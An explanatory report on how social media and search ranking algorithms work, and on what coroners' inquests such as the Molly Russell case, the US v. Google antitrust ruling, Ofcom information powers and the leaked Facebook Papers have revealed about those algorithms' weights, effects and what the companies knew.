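# What inquests, lawsuits and regulator demands have revealed about deployed algorithms

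## How ranking systems work and how the law obtains evidence about them

A ranking system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as posts in a social media feed, links under a search query or hotels on a booking site. The companies that run these systems publish fairly general accounts of how they work, and much of the more specific knowledge has come from legal processes. Coroners have investigated deaths, people and governments have sued and obtained internal files, employees have copied documents and passed them to the authorities, and regulators have ordered companies to answer questions. The resulting material ranges in reliability from accusations that a lawyer drafted before seeing any evidence to findings that a judge reached after weeks of testimony.

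### From candidates to a screen

A large platform has too many items to score while a user waits, so its ranking system first gathers a smaller set of candidates. Meta says that on Facebook these are mainly recent posts from friends, followed Pages and joined Groups. X (formerly Twitter) explains in the notes to its published code (X, 2026) that its For You feed draws mainly on posts from accounts the user follows and posts from other accounts that a model matches to the user's past engagement. Engagement means what users do with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or continuing to watch.

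Web search narrows its material in the same way. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *United States of America v. Google LLC* (2024) that trillions of information sources exist and that a search engine's index covers hundreds of billions of them. For a given query, the engine retrieves tens of thousands of these, scores several hundred in detail and shows the top ten or so.

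A trained model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways. X lists fifteen responses, including liking, replying, blocking the author and reporting the post. Meta says Facebook's Feed uses over 100 prediction models and thousands of input signals, including the phone's battery level. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the most important input is past behaviour, meaning how similar users responded to similar posts. The predictions aren't very accurate for individuals, though they work much better in aggregate. By the essay's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

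The system then has to turn many predictions into one number. Most platforms use mainly a weighted sum, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) calls the "value model":

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The model learns the probabilities from data. People at the company typically choose the weights to reflect how much the company wants each kind of response. Actions such as blocking or reporting carry negative weights.

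A single setting can strongly affect how a system ranks posts. In an invented example, two posts are candidates for the top of a feed, and the system predicts only likes and comments. A like has a weight of 1.

| | Friend's holiday photo | Argument about a new road |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a like | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Predicted probability of a comment | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Score if a comment has weight 2 | 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34 | 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26 |
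| Score if a comment has weight 5 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 |

Raising the comment weight from 2 to anything above about 3.3 moves the argument ahead of the photo, even though the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same. The argument could also have come first with the weight still at 2, if the model had raised its predicted chance of a comment from 0.08 to 0.13. Someone watching the screen would see the same reversal in both cases and could not tell which change had caused it.

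The weights in X's ranking code multiply the chance that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog post whose writer went through the code with the help of AI, gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. These figures led to the popular but mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the two terms are +0.025 and −0.023, which nearly cancel.

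Filters and adjustments also affect what users see. X removes duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors before scoring, and deleted posts, spam and gore afterward. According to the blog post's reading of the code, X reduces the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its original value, and keeps 50 posts after ranking so that 35 can appear. Facebook adds recommended posts and advertisements after scoring the posts from a user's own connections. An investigator who has only the scoring formula may therefore be unable to explain why a given item appeared.

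### What the system leaves behind

Each of these steps leaves evidence. The code shows which operations run and in what order, and sometimes it contains a choice that is recorded nowhere else. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) gives an example from outside ranking, in which an audit examined FST, a program that analyses DNA for criminal cases. The source code excluded certain weakly informative locations in the DNA. Nobody could have learned this from the documentation, and the exclusion was later found to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

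Code alone can still leave out a lot. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the partial ranking code that Twitter released in 2023 highly redacted and incomplete. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported similar complaints from researchers about a release in early 2026. X went considerably further that August and published its weights, filters and core ranking code, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still have no sure way to confirm that the published version is the one running on the company's servers, but an engineer can be made to answer that question under oath.

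Dated weight settings show what the company chose to favour at the time. The date matters because platforms change these settings often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already updated its file once since publishing it. An investigator can run the trained model. In a replay, the investigator runs a system again from recorded conditions, often with one thing changed, to see whether its behaviour changes. This requires the model as it stood at the time, and Cen and colleagues warn that a company may have updated or retired that model before anyone examines it.

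A log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, produced or did, and it is usually the best evidence of what one person saw. It contains only what the company decided to keep. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code stores a user's scored candidate posts for three minutes so that a refresh loads faster. Unless the company also saves those scores elsewhere for longer, nobody can look them up a year later.

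Internal experiments give the most direct evidence of a ranking system's effects. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed version of the system to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else, which separates the effect of the change from users' own habits. Companies run these tests routinely but seldom publish the results. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay identified only two published studies by major platforms of what their own algorithms did. Staff messages and reports show what employees believed, worried about and decided, as long as the messages survive. In the Google case, the government asked for sanctions because Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, but the court declined to impose any.

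### Four questions

Evidence about a ranking system can answer four questions: what the system showed a person or did to them (exposure); which inputs, weights and rules made it behave as it did (mechanism); what difference its behaviour made to a person or group (effect); and what the company knew about the behaviour or its effects, and when (knowledge).

Suppose a log records that a feed showed a fourteen-year-old 300 videos about extreme dieting in one month. The log proves that she was shown the videos, but not why they kept coming. She may have searched for them, the system may have put a high weight on watch time, or the model may have matched her with other users who watch such videos. If the company hands over its model and weights, an expert might work out the reason and still not know whether the videos made her ill or whether an illness already under way drew her to them. None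 of this evidence shows whether anyone at the company had noticed the pattern.

Outsiders without legal powers can learn something about ranking systems, mostly about what users are shown. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who completed a survey about their values. The researchers compared each person's For You feed with the feed of accounts that person followed, and found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values. They attribute this to the weight X places on engagement, since people often respond to what annoys them. That explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from comparing feeds. The comparison does not measure harm and could not have revealed what X's staff knew.

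A ranking system's mechanism is especially hard to separate from its effects because users and software respond to each other. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay rejects the choice between saying that YouTube's algorithm pushes people into "rabbit holes" and saying that people go there of their own accord. A model learns from clicks, its output changes what people can click on next, and the new clicks go back into the model.

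### Who can compel evidence

An inquest is a coroner's public inquiry into who died, when, where and how. It does not decide legal liability. In England and Wales, a coroner can order witnesses to testify and organisations to produce documents. Because the inquiry starts from one person's death, the coroner tends to ask what that person saw.

In a lawsuit, each side can compel the other to provide documents, data and testimony during a stage called discovery. In the Google case, discovery lasted more than two years and produced millions of pages and petabytes of data. US federal courts limit discovery to material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, and companies often dispute both points. Courts keep much of the exchanged material from the public by sealing the filings that contain it.

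Regulators can issue an information demand, a legally binding order to answer questions or supply records. They often need no proof of wrongdoing to send one, and they can ask several companies the same questions at once. The answers may stay confidential, in which case the public sees only the regulator's summary.

When an employee leaks documents as a whistleblower, the employee chooses which ones to copy, and the company has no chance to add context before the public sees them. Whistleblower laws can protect the employee from retaliation, but they don't establish that the documents are accurate. The documents can still be very specific. The best-known public account of Facebook's ranking formula, including its weights, rests partly on documents that former employee Frances Haugen took with her.

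In the United States, Section 230 also shields online services from many claims over content posted by others. Under this law, a service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of what someone else wrote, though it can still be liable for content it develops itself. People suing over ranking therefore tend to challenge the product's design rather than individual posts. If a court accepts the defence at the start of a case, the plaintiff will usually never see the service's internal documents.

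On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that it did not yet have jurisdiction to hear Meta's early appeal in the litigation over social media addiction. It reasoned that Section 230 can provide a defence to liability but gives no immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The ruling allowed about 2,400 suits to go ahead, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026). The defendants also include Google and TikTok, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026). The court left open whether Section 230 protects the companies against these particular claims, so they can raise it again.

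### From allegation to finding

The Google case went through every stage, so it is useful for comparing how much weight each kind of statement deserves. It began in October 2020 with a complaint from the Justice Department and 11 states. A complaint contains one side's allegations, which lawyers often write before they have seen the other side's files. The court later found for the government on the central allegation, that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. Other allegations failed, including several on which the judge ruled for Google before trial. One of those concerned its voice assistant.

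A document is stronger evidence than an allegation, but it often proves less than it appears to. In late 2020 Google estimated that Apple would have to spend around $20 billion to reproduce the technical infrastructure behind Google's search engine. The document is good evidence that Google made this estimate, but it doesn't establish that the estimate was right, so the court's finding says that "Google estimated" the figure. The same caution applies to an engineer's worried email or a slide with an alarming number.

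Witnesses testify under oath, and the other side can usually question them. Witnesses can explain what a document meant and whether anyone acted on it. They can also forget things, and an employee may have reasons to present the company's conduct favorably.

A finding is what the judge or other decision-maker concludes after weighing all of this evidence. The Google trial lasted nine weeks and included more than 3,500 exhibits, and the findings of fact in the 2024 ruling cite the testimony and exhibits that support them. The description of search ranking given earlier rests largely on the testimony of a witness named Nayak. A court makes only the findings it needs to decide the dispute before it. The Google case concerned contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, and the judge headed his account of how search works "Greatly Simplified". Cen and colleagues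 found that disputes over AI systems are frequently dismissed or settled before trial, which leaves the public with allegations and perhaps a few documents rather than findings.

Civil courts generally treat a fact as established if it is more likely than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or the preponderance of the evidence in the United States, and coroners in England and Wales use it too. It is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction, and lower than most scientists would accept for a causal claim. A judge can word a finding the same way whether they are 55% or 99% sure of it.

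The side that carries the burden of proof loses when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing, so a company can win without a court finding that it did no harm. On Google's tool for buying search advertisements, for example, the 2024 ruling held only that the states had not proven harm to competition.

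## Inquests and public inquiries into deaths

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London, died from an act of self-harm on 21 November 2017. Andrew Walker, the senior coroner for North London, opened an investigation the same day. He delivered his conclusion on 30 September 2022, after a two-week inquest that examined, among other things, what she had seen on Instagram and Pinterest. Her family's lawyers spent much of the time in between trying to get records from the companies, chiefly Instagram's owner, Meta.

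### Five years of requests

The Legal Aid Agency initially refused to fund lawyers for Molly Russell's family, on the ground that the inquest was not of wider public interest. The family won funding on appeal, according to *Pre-inquest reviews into the death of Molly Russell* (2021) by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented them. Pinterest handed over material in 2020 and Facebook (now Meta) did so later that year, according to *Coroner in Molly Russell inquest concerned that more children at risk* (2021) by 1COR, the family's barristers' chambers.

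The family's solicitor, Varney (2022), recalls in *A family’s battle against the tech giants* that Pinterest supplied its records promptly and all at once. They showed when Molly had engaged with each "pin" (an image or link on the site) and whether she had saved it, zoomed in on it or just paused on it. Meta's records listed only the Instagram posts she had liked, saved or shared. Meta's first batch reached the lawyers the night before a hearing in late September 2020.

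At the next hearing, in February 2021, the family's barrister, Oliver Sanders, described "enormous" spreadsheets with redactions and links to private or deactivated profiles. He said Facebook was willing to discuss the problem of opening the links, but not what other data it might have. More material came in April 2022, when the inquest had been due to take place. The last batch arrived on the evening of 23 August, four weeks before the inquest began. It contained over 1,200 posts, including some of the most horrific videos later shown in court.

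The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that Molly's family set up, made further allegations in a letter to a justice minister, *Extending the Duty of Candour to tech companies* (2025). The letter alleges that Meta was unwilling rather than unable to supply the full data, and that this emerged only under sustained questioning from the coroner. It also alleges that Meta refused to disclose research it had commissioned on the impact of suicide and self-harm content, even though its witness repeatedly relied on that research. If so, the coroner heard Meta's conclusions without being able to check them, and lost a possible source of evidence about what the company knew.

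### 2,100 posts out of 16,300

Of the 16,300 Instagram posts that Molly "saved, shared or liked" in her last six months, 2,100, or about 13%, related to depression, self-harm or suicide. This is the best-known figure from the inquest, but some accounts wrongly describe the 16,300 as posts she viewed. *Molly’s Inquest*, the Molly Rose Foundation's day-by-day account of the hearings, and The Independent's *Molly Russell* both use the "saved, shared or liked" description. Varney, who went through the spreadsheets, says Meta never supplied everything Molly viewed, so the lawyers had no larger set of posts to count.

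The difference matters because a person's likes depend on her own reactions as well as on what the system shows her. Suppose Molly liked, saved or shared one in ten of the ordinary posts Instagram showed her. The 14,200 ordinary posts in the records would then imply that it had shown her 142,000. If she responded to one in four of the posts about depression, self-harm or suicide, Instagram had shown her 8,400 of those, or just under 6% of her feed. But people also stare at disturbing images without tapping anything. If she responded to only one in twenty, Instagram had shown her 42,000 of them, or 23%. These response rates are invented, and the public evidence doesn't include the real ones, so the true share could have been well below or well above 13%.

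Even a complete list of what she saw would have mixed posts from accounts she had chosen to follow with posts that Instagram had picked for her. Police who examined her phone told the court that Instagram had recommended 476 accounts to her, 34 of which had sad or depressive content, according to Campaign Asia. That is 7% of the accounts, but the share of posts may have differed because one account can publish many posts a day. The same article says that she liked, saved or shared posts around 130 times a day. But 16,300 posts over six months is about 90 a day, so the higher figure must count something else or be mistaken.

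Pinterest's emails to Molly were clearer evidence of recommendation, because they showed what the company had chosen to send her without any need to infer it from her behaviour. One email seen by the inquest was headed "10 depression pins you might like".

### The witnesses

Judson Hoffman, Pinterest's head of community operations, testified on 22 September 2022 that the site was "not safe" when Molly Russell used it. He said he deeply regretted the posts she had seen and would not show them to his own children. He also accepted that content breaking Pinterest's rules on self-harm and suicide "still likely exists on our platform", as LBC's *Boss admits Pinterest ‘not safe’ when Molly Russell used site* (2022) reported. These admissions carry some weight because they went against his employer's interests, but he did not say that Pinterest had caused Molly's death.

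Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, gave evidence over two days. When the coroner asked whether the material the family considered to encourage suicide or self-harm was safe, she answered "yes, it is safe", according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022). She argued that people should be able to express themselves and that such posts were often a cry for help. She conceded that two of the posts shown to the inquest would have broken Instagram's policies and apologised that Molly had seen them.

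Sanders also asked Lagone about content ranking, which Instagram introduced in 2016, around the time Molly joined, to sort and personalise posts. Lagone denied that Instagram had treated children as "guinea pigs" when it launched the system. Both companies sent witnesses who worked on content and users' wellbeing. In the published accounts, their evidence is mostly about whether particular posts were acceptable, and very little of it is about how the software selected them.

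The main expert evidence on how the material affected Molly came from Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist. He told the inquest that it would "certainly affect her and made her feel more hopeless", and that it had left him unable to sleep well for weeks. He based his opinion of its effect on her on the posts and his clinical knowledge, since the coroner called for an expert only after Molly's death. It is hard to infer her reaction from his own. Varney notes that Molly came across the dark posts among others about celebrities, music, food and television, whereas an expert reviewing the evidence would have concentrated on the worst of it. But he was an adult professional who knew what to expect, while she was a depressed 14-year-old who probably had no warning.

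### What the coroner found

Walker concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while she had depression and was suffering "the negative effects of on-line content". Two weeks later, he set out his reasoning in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*. Coroners send these reports to people or organisations that could act to stop similar deaths. Walker found it likely that the material Molly had viewed harmed her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

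"Likely" reflects the coroner's standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. "More than minimal" is a low threshold for the size of the contribution. The finding allows for depression having been the main cause, and Walker didn't say that Molly would have lived if she had never seen the posts.

His findings about algorithms are narrower than many retellings of the case suggest. He found that the platform's algorithms had led, in some circumstances, to "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of them "selected and provided without Molly requesting them". His finding about the effect of these binges was conditional. He wrote that, "if involving this content", they were likely to have had a negative effect on her. His finding about the cause of death covers all the harmful material Molly viewed, and he did not say how much of it the platforms had recommended and how much she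 had searched for or followed.

He also did not explain why the algorithms had selected it. His report mentions no code, weights or internal experiments, and neither do the accounts of the hearings published by the family's lawyers and the foundation. According to a pre-inquest hearing in 2020, the inquest would look at how algorithms designed to keep users on the platforms might have contributed to Molly's death. The strongest evidence was about what she had been shown. Experts gave opinions on its effect, but there was very little evidence about how the algorithms worked.

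Babbs (2022), in *Reflections on the inquest into the death of Molly Russell*, wrote that the inquest had revealed harm from recommender algorithms that the platforms designed to maximise the time users spend on them. In Babbs's account, the algorithms had correctly identified suicide and depression as subjects that would hold Molly's attention. This could well be true, given how engagement-based ranking works, but Walker, the coroner, made no such finding. Molly's family said that tech platforms had been "formally held responsible for the death of a child". That also goes further than the inquest's conclusion, because an inquest cannot decide legal liability.

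### The replies

The report raised six concerns. Four were that the platforms did not separate children from adults, verify age at registration, match content to age or let parents link to a child's account. The other two were that parents could neither see nor control what their children viewed, and that the platforms used algorithms to provide content together with adverts. Walker sent the report to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter, which had 56 days to reply. A recipient must say what it will do or explain why it proposes to do nothing, but it need not adopt the coroner's suggestions.

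Pinterest made the most specific promises about its software. In its *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022), it committed to developing ways to limit how much depressive content it distributed to teenagers, such as no longer showing "more like this" prompts to a teenager who had looked at a depressive pin. It also planned to have an outside firm test its moderation of self-harm and suicide content, and aimed to do all of this by the end of 2023.

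Meta's reply, *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022), mostly listed measures it had already introduced, such as putting new Instagram users under 16 on the strictest setting for sensitive recommendations and nudging teenagers towards other topics if they had been dwelling on one type of content. Meta said that its algorithms use many signals to show people what they are likely to find most interesting, and that this practice is almost universal online. It did not say how much weight each signal carries or explain how Instagram had ranked posts for a 14-year-old in 2017.

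Snap (2022) replied that Snapchat opens to a camera rather than an algorithmic feed, but acknowledged using some algorithms in its public sections. Twitter's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023) noted that the company had not been an "interested person", someone with a formal right to take part, so it had been unable to consider the evidence. Molly had liked 4,100 tweets in her last six months, according to Sanders. The Molly Rose Foundation called the platforms' replies "underwhelming and unsurprising" in *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report*.

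Donelan (2022), speaking for the government as culture secretary, pointed to the Online Safety Bill. The bill would give the communications regulator, Ofcom, power to question companies about their algorithms, and would make senior managers criminally liable if they failed to ensure that their company answered.

### A dead child's data

Parliament passed the bill the following year. Since 1 April 2024, section 101 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* has allowed Ofcom to demand information from online services on behalf of a coroner who is investigating a child's death. The coroner first sends Ofcom a formal notice. *Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), the Chief Coroner's guidance, lists examples of what Ofcom can obtain, such as everything the child encountered, how it reached the child (including the role of algorithms), and whether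 the child viewed, shared, enlarged or paused on it. A full answer would supply the posts missing from Meta's spreadsheets and at least some evidence of how content reached the child.

The guidance is more cautious than the Act about requests for information on how algorithms work. It suggests that a coroner might do better to ask for a description of how a recommender system operates than for its code. This is sensible advice for a coroner's office with no engineers, but the description is the company's own account of its software, and an expert cannot run a description to test whether changing one setting would have changed what the child saw.

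None of this helps if the company has already deleted the data, and the guidance warns that some services do so very quickly. Walker had asked the government to consider the retention of material viewed by children. Since 30 September 2025, Ofcom has had to issue a data preservation notice when a coroner investigating a child's death asks for one. The notice requires a service to keep whatever it holds about the child for a year, and the coroner can extend that by up to six months at a time. Ministers had at first limited the power to suspected suicides, then widened it to all inquests involving children, according to 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights welcomes Data Bill changes on access to data for child inquests*.

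Coroners have used the preservation power far more than the power to obtain data. These are the numbers of requests they sent, from Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026):

| | 2024, from April | 2025 | 2026, to 29 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| To preserve data | not yet available | 26, from 30 September | 93 |
| To obtain data | 4 | 2 | 7 |

Ofcom said in October 2024 that all four requests to obtain data that year concerned a single investigation. The three coroner areas that sent such requests in 2026 had all asked the previous autumn for data to be preserved, which suggests that the two powers are working in sequence as Parliament intended. Services responded to every request, but Ofcom counts a demand for information as answered if the service supplied the material "in full or in part", so Meta's incomplete spreadsheets would have counted. Ofcom can also write its own report to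 assist a coroner, which would be an obvious place to explain how a recommender system had behaved, but it had not issued any by July 2026.

Companies have also resisted coroners since the Act took effect. According to the Molly Rose Foundation letter, Google declined to provide information to the inquest into the death of 16-year-old Leo Barber, who had been using a suicide forum, because the company that held the information, Google LLC, was outside the jurisdiction of England and Wales. The coroner then sent Google a prevention of future deaths report, according to the same letter. A coroner who goes through Ofcom gains access to the regulator's enforcement powers, but the Chief Coroner's guidance accepts that foreign law can limit what Ofcom obtains.

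Bereaved parents have also tried to reopen older cases. Jools Sweeney died in April 2022, aged 14. His inquest that September lasted 23 minutes and heard no live witnesses, according to Carter (2026), in *High Court quashes Jools Sweeney inquest, orders fresh hearing*. His mother, Ellen Roome, asked the High Court for a new inquest, and neither the coroner nor TikTok opposed her. On 16 July 2026 Warby and Williams (2026), in *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire*, granted the application. Solicitors Journal's *Roome v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* attributes the decision to unexamined social media data and gaps in the original investigation. The judges did not find that social media had played a part in his death. Roome plans to request his data through the coroner, but the preservation power came into force more than three years after he died, so services may no longer have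 all of it.

She had meanwhile campaigned for preservation to start automatically. The result, known as Jools' Law, is section 247 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. It provides for senior coroners to notify Ofcom when a child aged 5 to 17 dies in their area, with some exceptions, as Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools’ Law* explains. Peers had argued about those exceptions in March, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records. Both sides agreed to leave out cases such as road accidents and deaths from illness in hospital. The government's draft also let coroners skip notifying Ofcom if they decided that the data was irrelevant to the death, which one peer called too broad. The objection has force because the coroner would be judging the relevance of records that nobody had yet seen.

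An inquest in Norfolk in October 2026 again produced evidence of what a child had viewed but did not explain the algorithm. The area coroner, Johanna Thompson, said that 14-year-old Adriana Retyte had looked at TikTok posts about suicide in the last week of her life, and that such material could have influenced her decision to kill herself. This is weaker than Walker's finding of a likely contribution. EconoTimes' *Molly Rose Foundation Urges TikTok Algorithm Inquiry After Girl's Death* reports that the foundation's chief executive, Andy Burrows, responded by calling on Ofcom to open a separate investigation into TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

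## Documents leaked by Facebook employees

Inquests have revealed very little about how feeds choose posts. Much of what the public knows about how Facebook chooses them comes from internal files that Frances Haugen, a product manager, secretly copied before she left the company in May 2021. The files include research reports, proposals, presentations and the comment threads in which employees argued about them.

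### From Haugen to the public

The Wall Street Journal published the first stories in September 2021, in a series called the Facebook Files. Haugen's lawyers also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. She revealed her identity in a television interview on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* reproduced the complaints, which the network had obtained from a source in Congress.

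Her lawyers gave Congress copies of the documents too, after removing the names of users and lower-level employees. A consortium of 17 news organisations obtained those copies, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, and the stories they ran that October became known as the Facebook Papers.

The SEC polices what companies tell investors, so each complaint accuses Facebook of misleading investors about a subject such as hate speech or teenagers' health. The lawyers chose the passages from internal documents in each complaint to support its accusation.

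Accounts of the leak's size vary. CBS refers to tens of thousands of documents, while Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab received about 20,000 images and over 800 documents from an anonymous source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The larger figures are probably page counts.

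Anyone with a free account can now read Harvard's set in FBarchive, a searchable archive that opened on 18 October 2023. Harvard researchers have used it to describe the findings and methods of 19 internal studies, according to the Shorenstein Center. The news site Gizmodo also published about 180 documents between April 2022 and June 2023, after a panel of mostly academics helped redact them. Gizmodo withheld two parts of a series explaining Facebook's 2018 ranking metric because they contained sensitive information about Meta, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

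### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He said that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. According to internal memos described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

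An internal note from December 2017 describes how employees chose the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after getting that feedback. The note set these values for the first half of 2018:

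| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz; 5, or 30 if "significant", according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

To count as significant, a comment needed at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words, so a five-word insult would probably have qualified. Facebook could then multiply the points by a factor based on how well the people involved knew each other, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

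These points made up a metric that Facebook used to judge whether the feed was succeeding. The ranking system predicted which posts would do well on that metric and moved them up. Using the points directly as ranking weights is a simplification, but it shows which posts the change favoured. Suppose the system predicts the following responses from every 1,000 people who see each of two posts. The numbers are invented.

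| | Birthday photo | Argument about a school dress code |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, 1 point | 120 → 120 | 20 → 20 |
| Reactions, 5 points | 6 "love" → 30 | 10 "angry" → 50 |
| Plain reshares, 5 points | 2 → 10 | 6 → 30 |
| Significant comments, 30 points | 2 → 60 | 8 → 240 |
| Total | 220 | 340 |

The photo gets six times as many likes as the argument but scores lower, because the argument's eight comments are worth more than all the interactions with the photo. This assumes that all the interactions are between friends and that friends have a multiplier of 1. If the people arguing knew each other only through a group, the argument's total would fall to 170, and the photo would score higher.

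### The angry reaction

Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction in steps. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) gives the sequence, and other reporters' accounts of the documents help date it.

| Period | "Love" | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2018 | 5 | 5 |
| Later cut in 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From about October 2020 | 2 | 0 |

Merrill and Oremus date the value of five to 2017, when Facebook was preparing the change. In an internal announcement in September 2020, Facebook forecast the cut to zero for around 1 October. Merrill and Oremus say "sad" went to 2 at that point, while a news report reproduced by Canal Meio puts it at 1.

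In late 2017, before the launch, an employee asked colleagues whether the fivefold weight on reactions would fill feeds with controversy, since a post about buying a coffee gets a few likes while news of a political brawl gets angry faces. Colleagues replied that it was possible. That year, the company told the website Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". The documents are good evidence of what the company knew, and they let readers compare its public statement with the actual setting.

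The angry reaction has attracted more attention than its effect on scores justifies. In the example above, if the other weights stayed the same, the October 2020 values reduce the argument's total to 290 and the photo's to 202, so the argument still scores higher. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". A 2020 document records 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones a week. At four points per reaction and one per like, the angry reactions would have contributed about 1.7 billion points, "love" 44 billion and likes 63 billion.

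That reply is reasonable for the feed as a whole, but less convincing for the posts that worried Facebook's researchers. They found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Even a small total number of angry reactions could matter a lot if they were concentrated on such posts.

Other settings could outweigh the reaction weights. Live video had a weight of up to 600, which Facebook capped at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored in the hundreds, but a few reached a billion. Facebook might halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but a post that started with a billion points would still be at the top of the feed. One employee called it a "scary thought" that civic demotions were not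 working.

### What Facebook's own studies found

Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for "64% of all extremist group joins", according to an internal presentation from 2016. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported the figure in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a year before Haugen left the company, and she was not the source. The presentation, credited to Facebook sociologist Monica Lee, concerned large political groups in Germany and found extremist content thriving in more than a third of them. Most of the recommended joins came through "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". The 64% figure also appears to cover only Germany, though other employees said the problem was not unique to that country.

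The 64% figure counts joins, and one enthusiast can join dozens of groups, so it does not show that Facebook led 64% of members there. It also has no comparison with other kinds of group. If recommendations produced 64% of joins to gardening groups as well, the tools were enlarging groups of every kind rather than favouring extremists. Some people who clicked on a recommendation would also have found the group by searching. The presentation is much stronger evidence that Facebook knew about the problem, because it was shown to colleagues in 2016 and included the line "our recommendation systems grow the problem". Facebook declined to answer questions about how it had dealt with this, and said it was "not the same company today".

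In another study, Facebook researchers created test accounts that followed mainstream conservative pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump, and recorded what the system recommended. Polarising content appeared within a day and conspiracy pages after two days, according to passages that CBS quotes from one of the SEC complaints. This appears to be the 2019 experiment that NBC San Diego describes under the title "Carol's Journey to QAnon". An advantage of the design is that a new account has no long history of clicks that could explain the recommendations. However, the study shows only what the system offered, and a real user might have ignored every suggestion.

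Facebook also tested changes to ranking. One part of the 2018 formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system expected people further along a chain of reshares to comment on it or share it. A user could therefore see a post partly because strangers were likely to argue about it later. In early tests, lowering this component for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

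This is about the strongest evidence in the leak that a ranking rule had an effect and that an executive weighed the remedy against engagement. The published account does not give the size of the reduction. According to Just Security, one of the complaints includes a figure of 30–50% less misinformation, but that was what internal teams projected would happen if Facebook removed the MSI model altogether.

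After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active. That conclusion may be premature, because Facebook changed several other weights in the same overhaul and stopped counting single-character comments. Unless the data scientists tested the angry weight separately, some of the improvement could have come from those changes.

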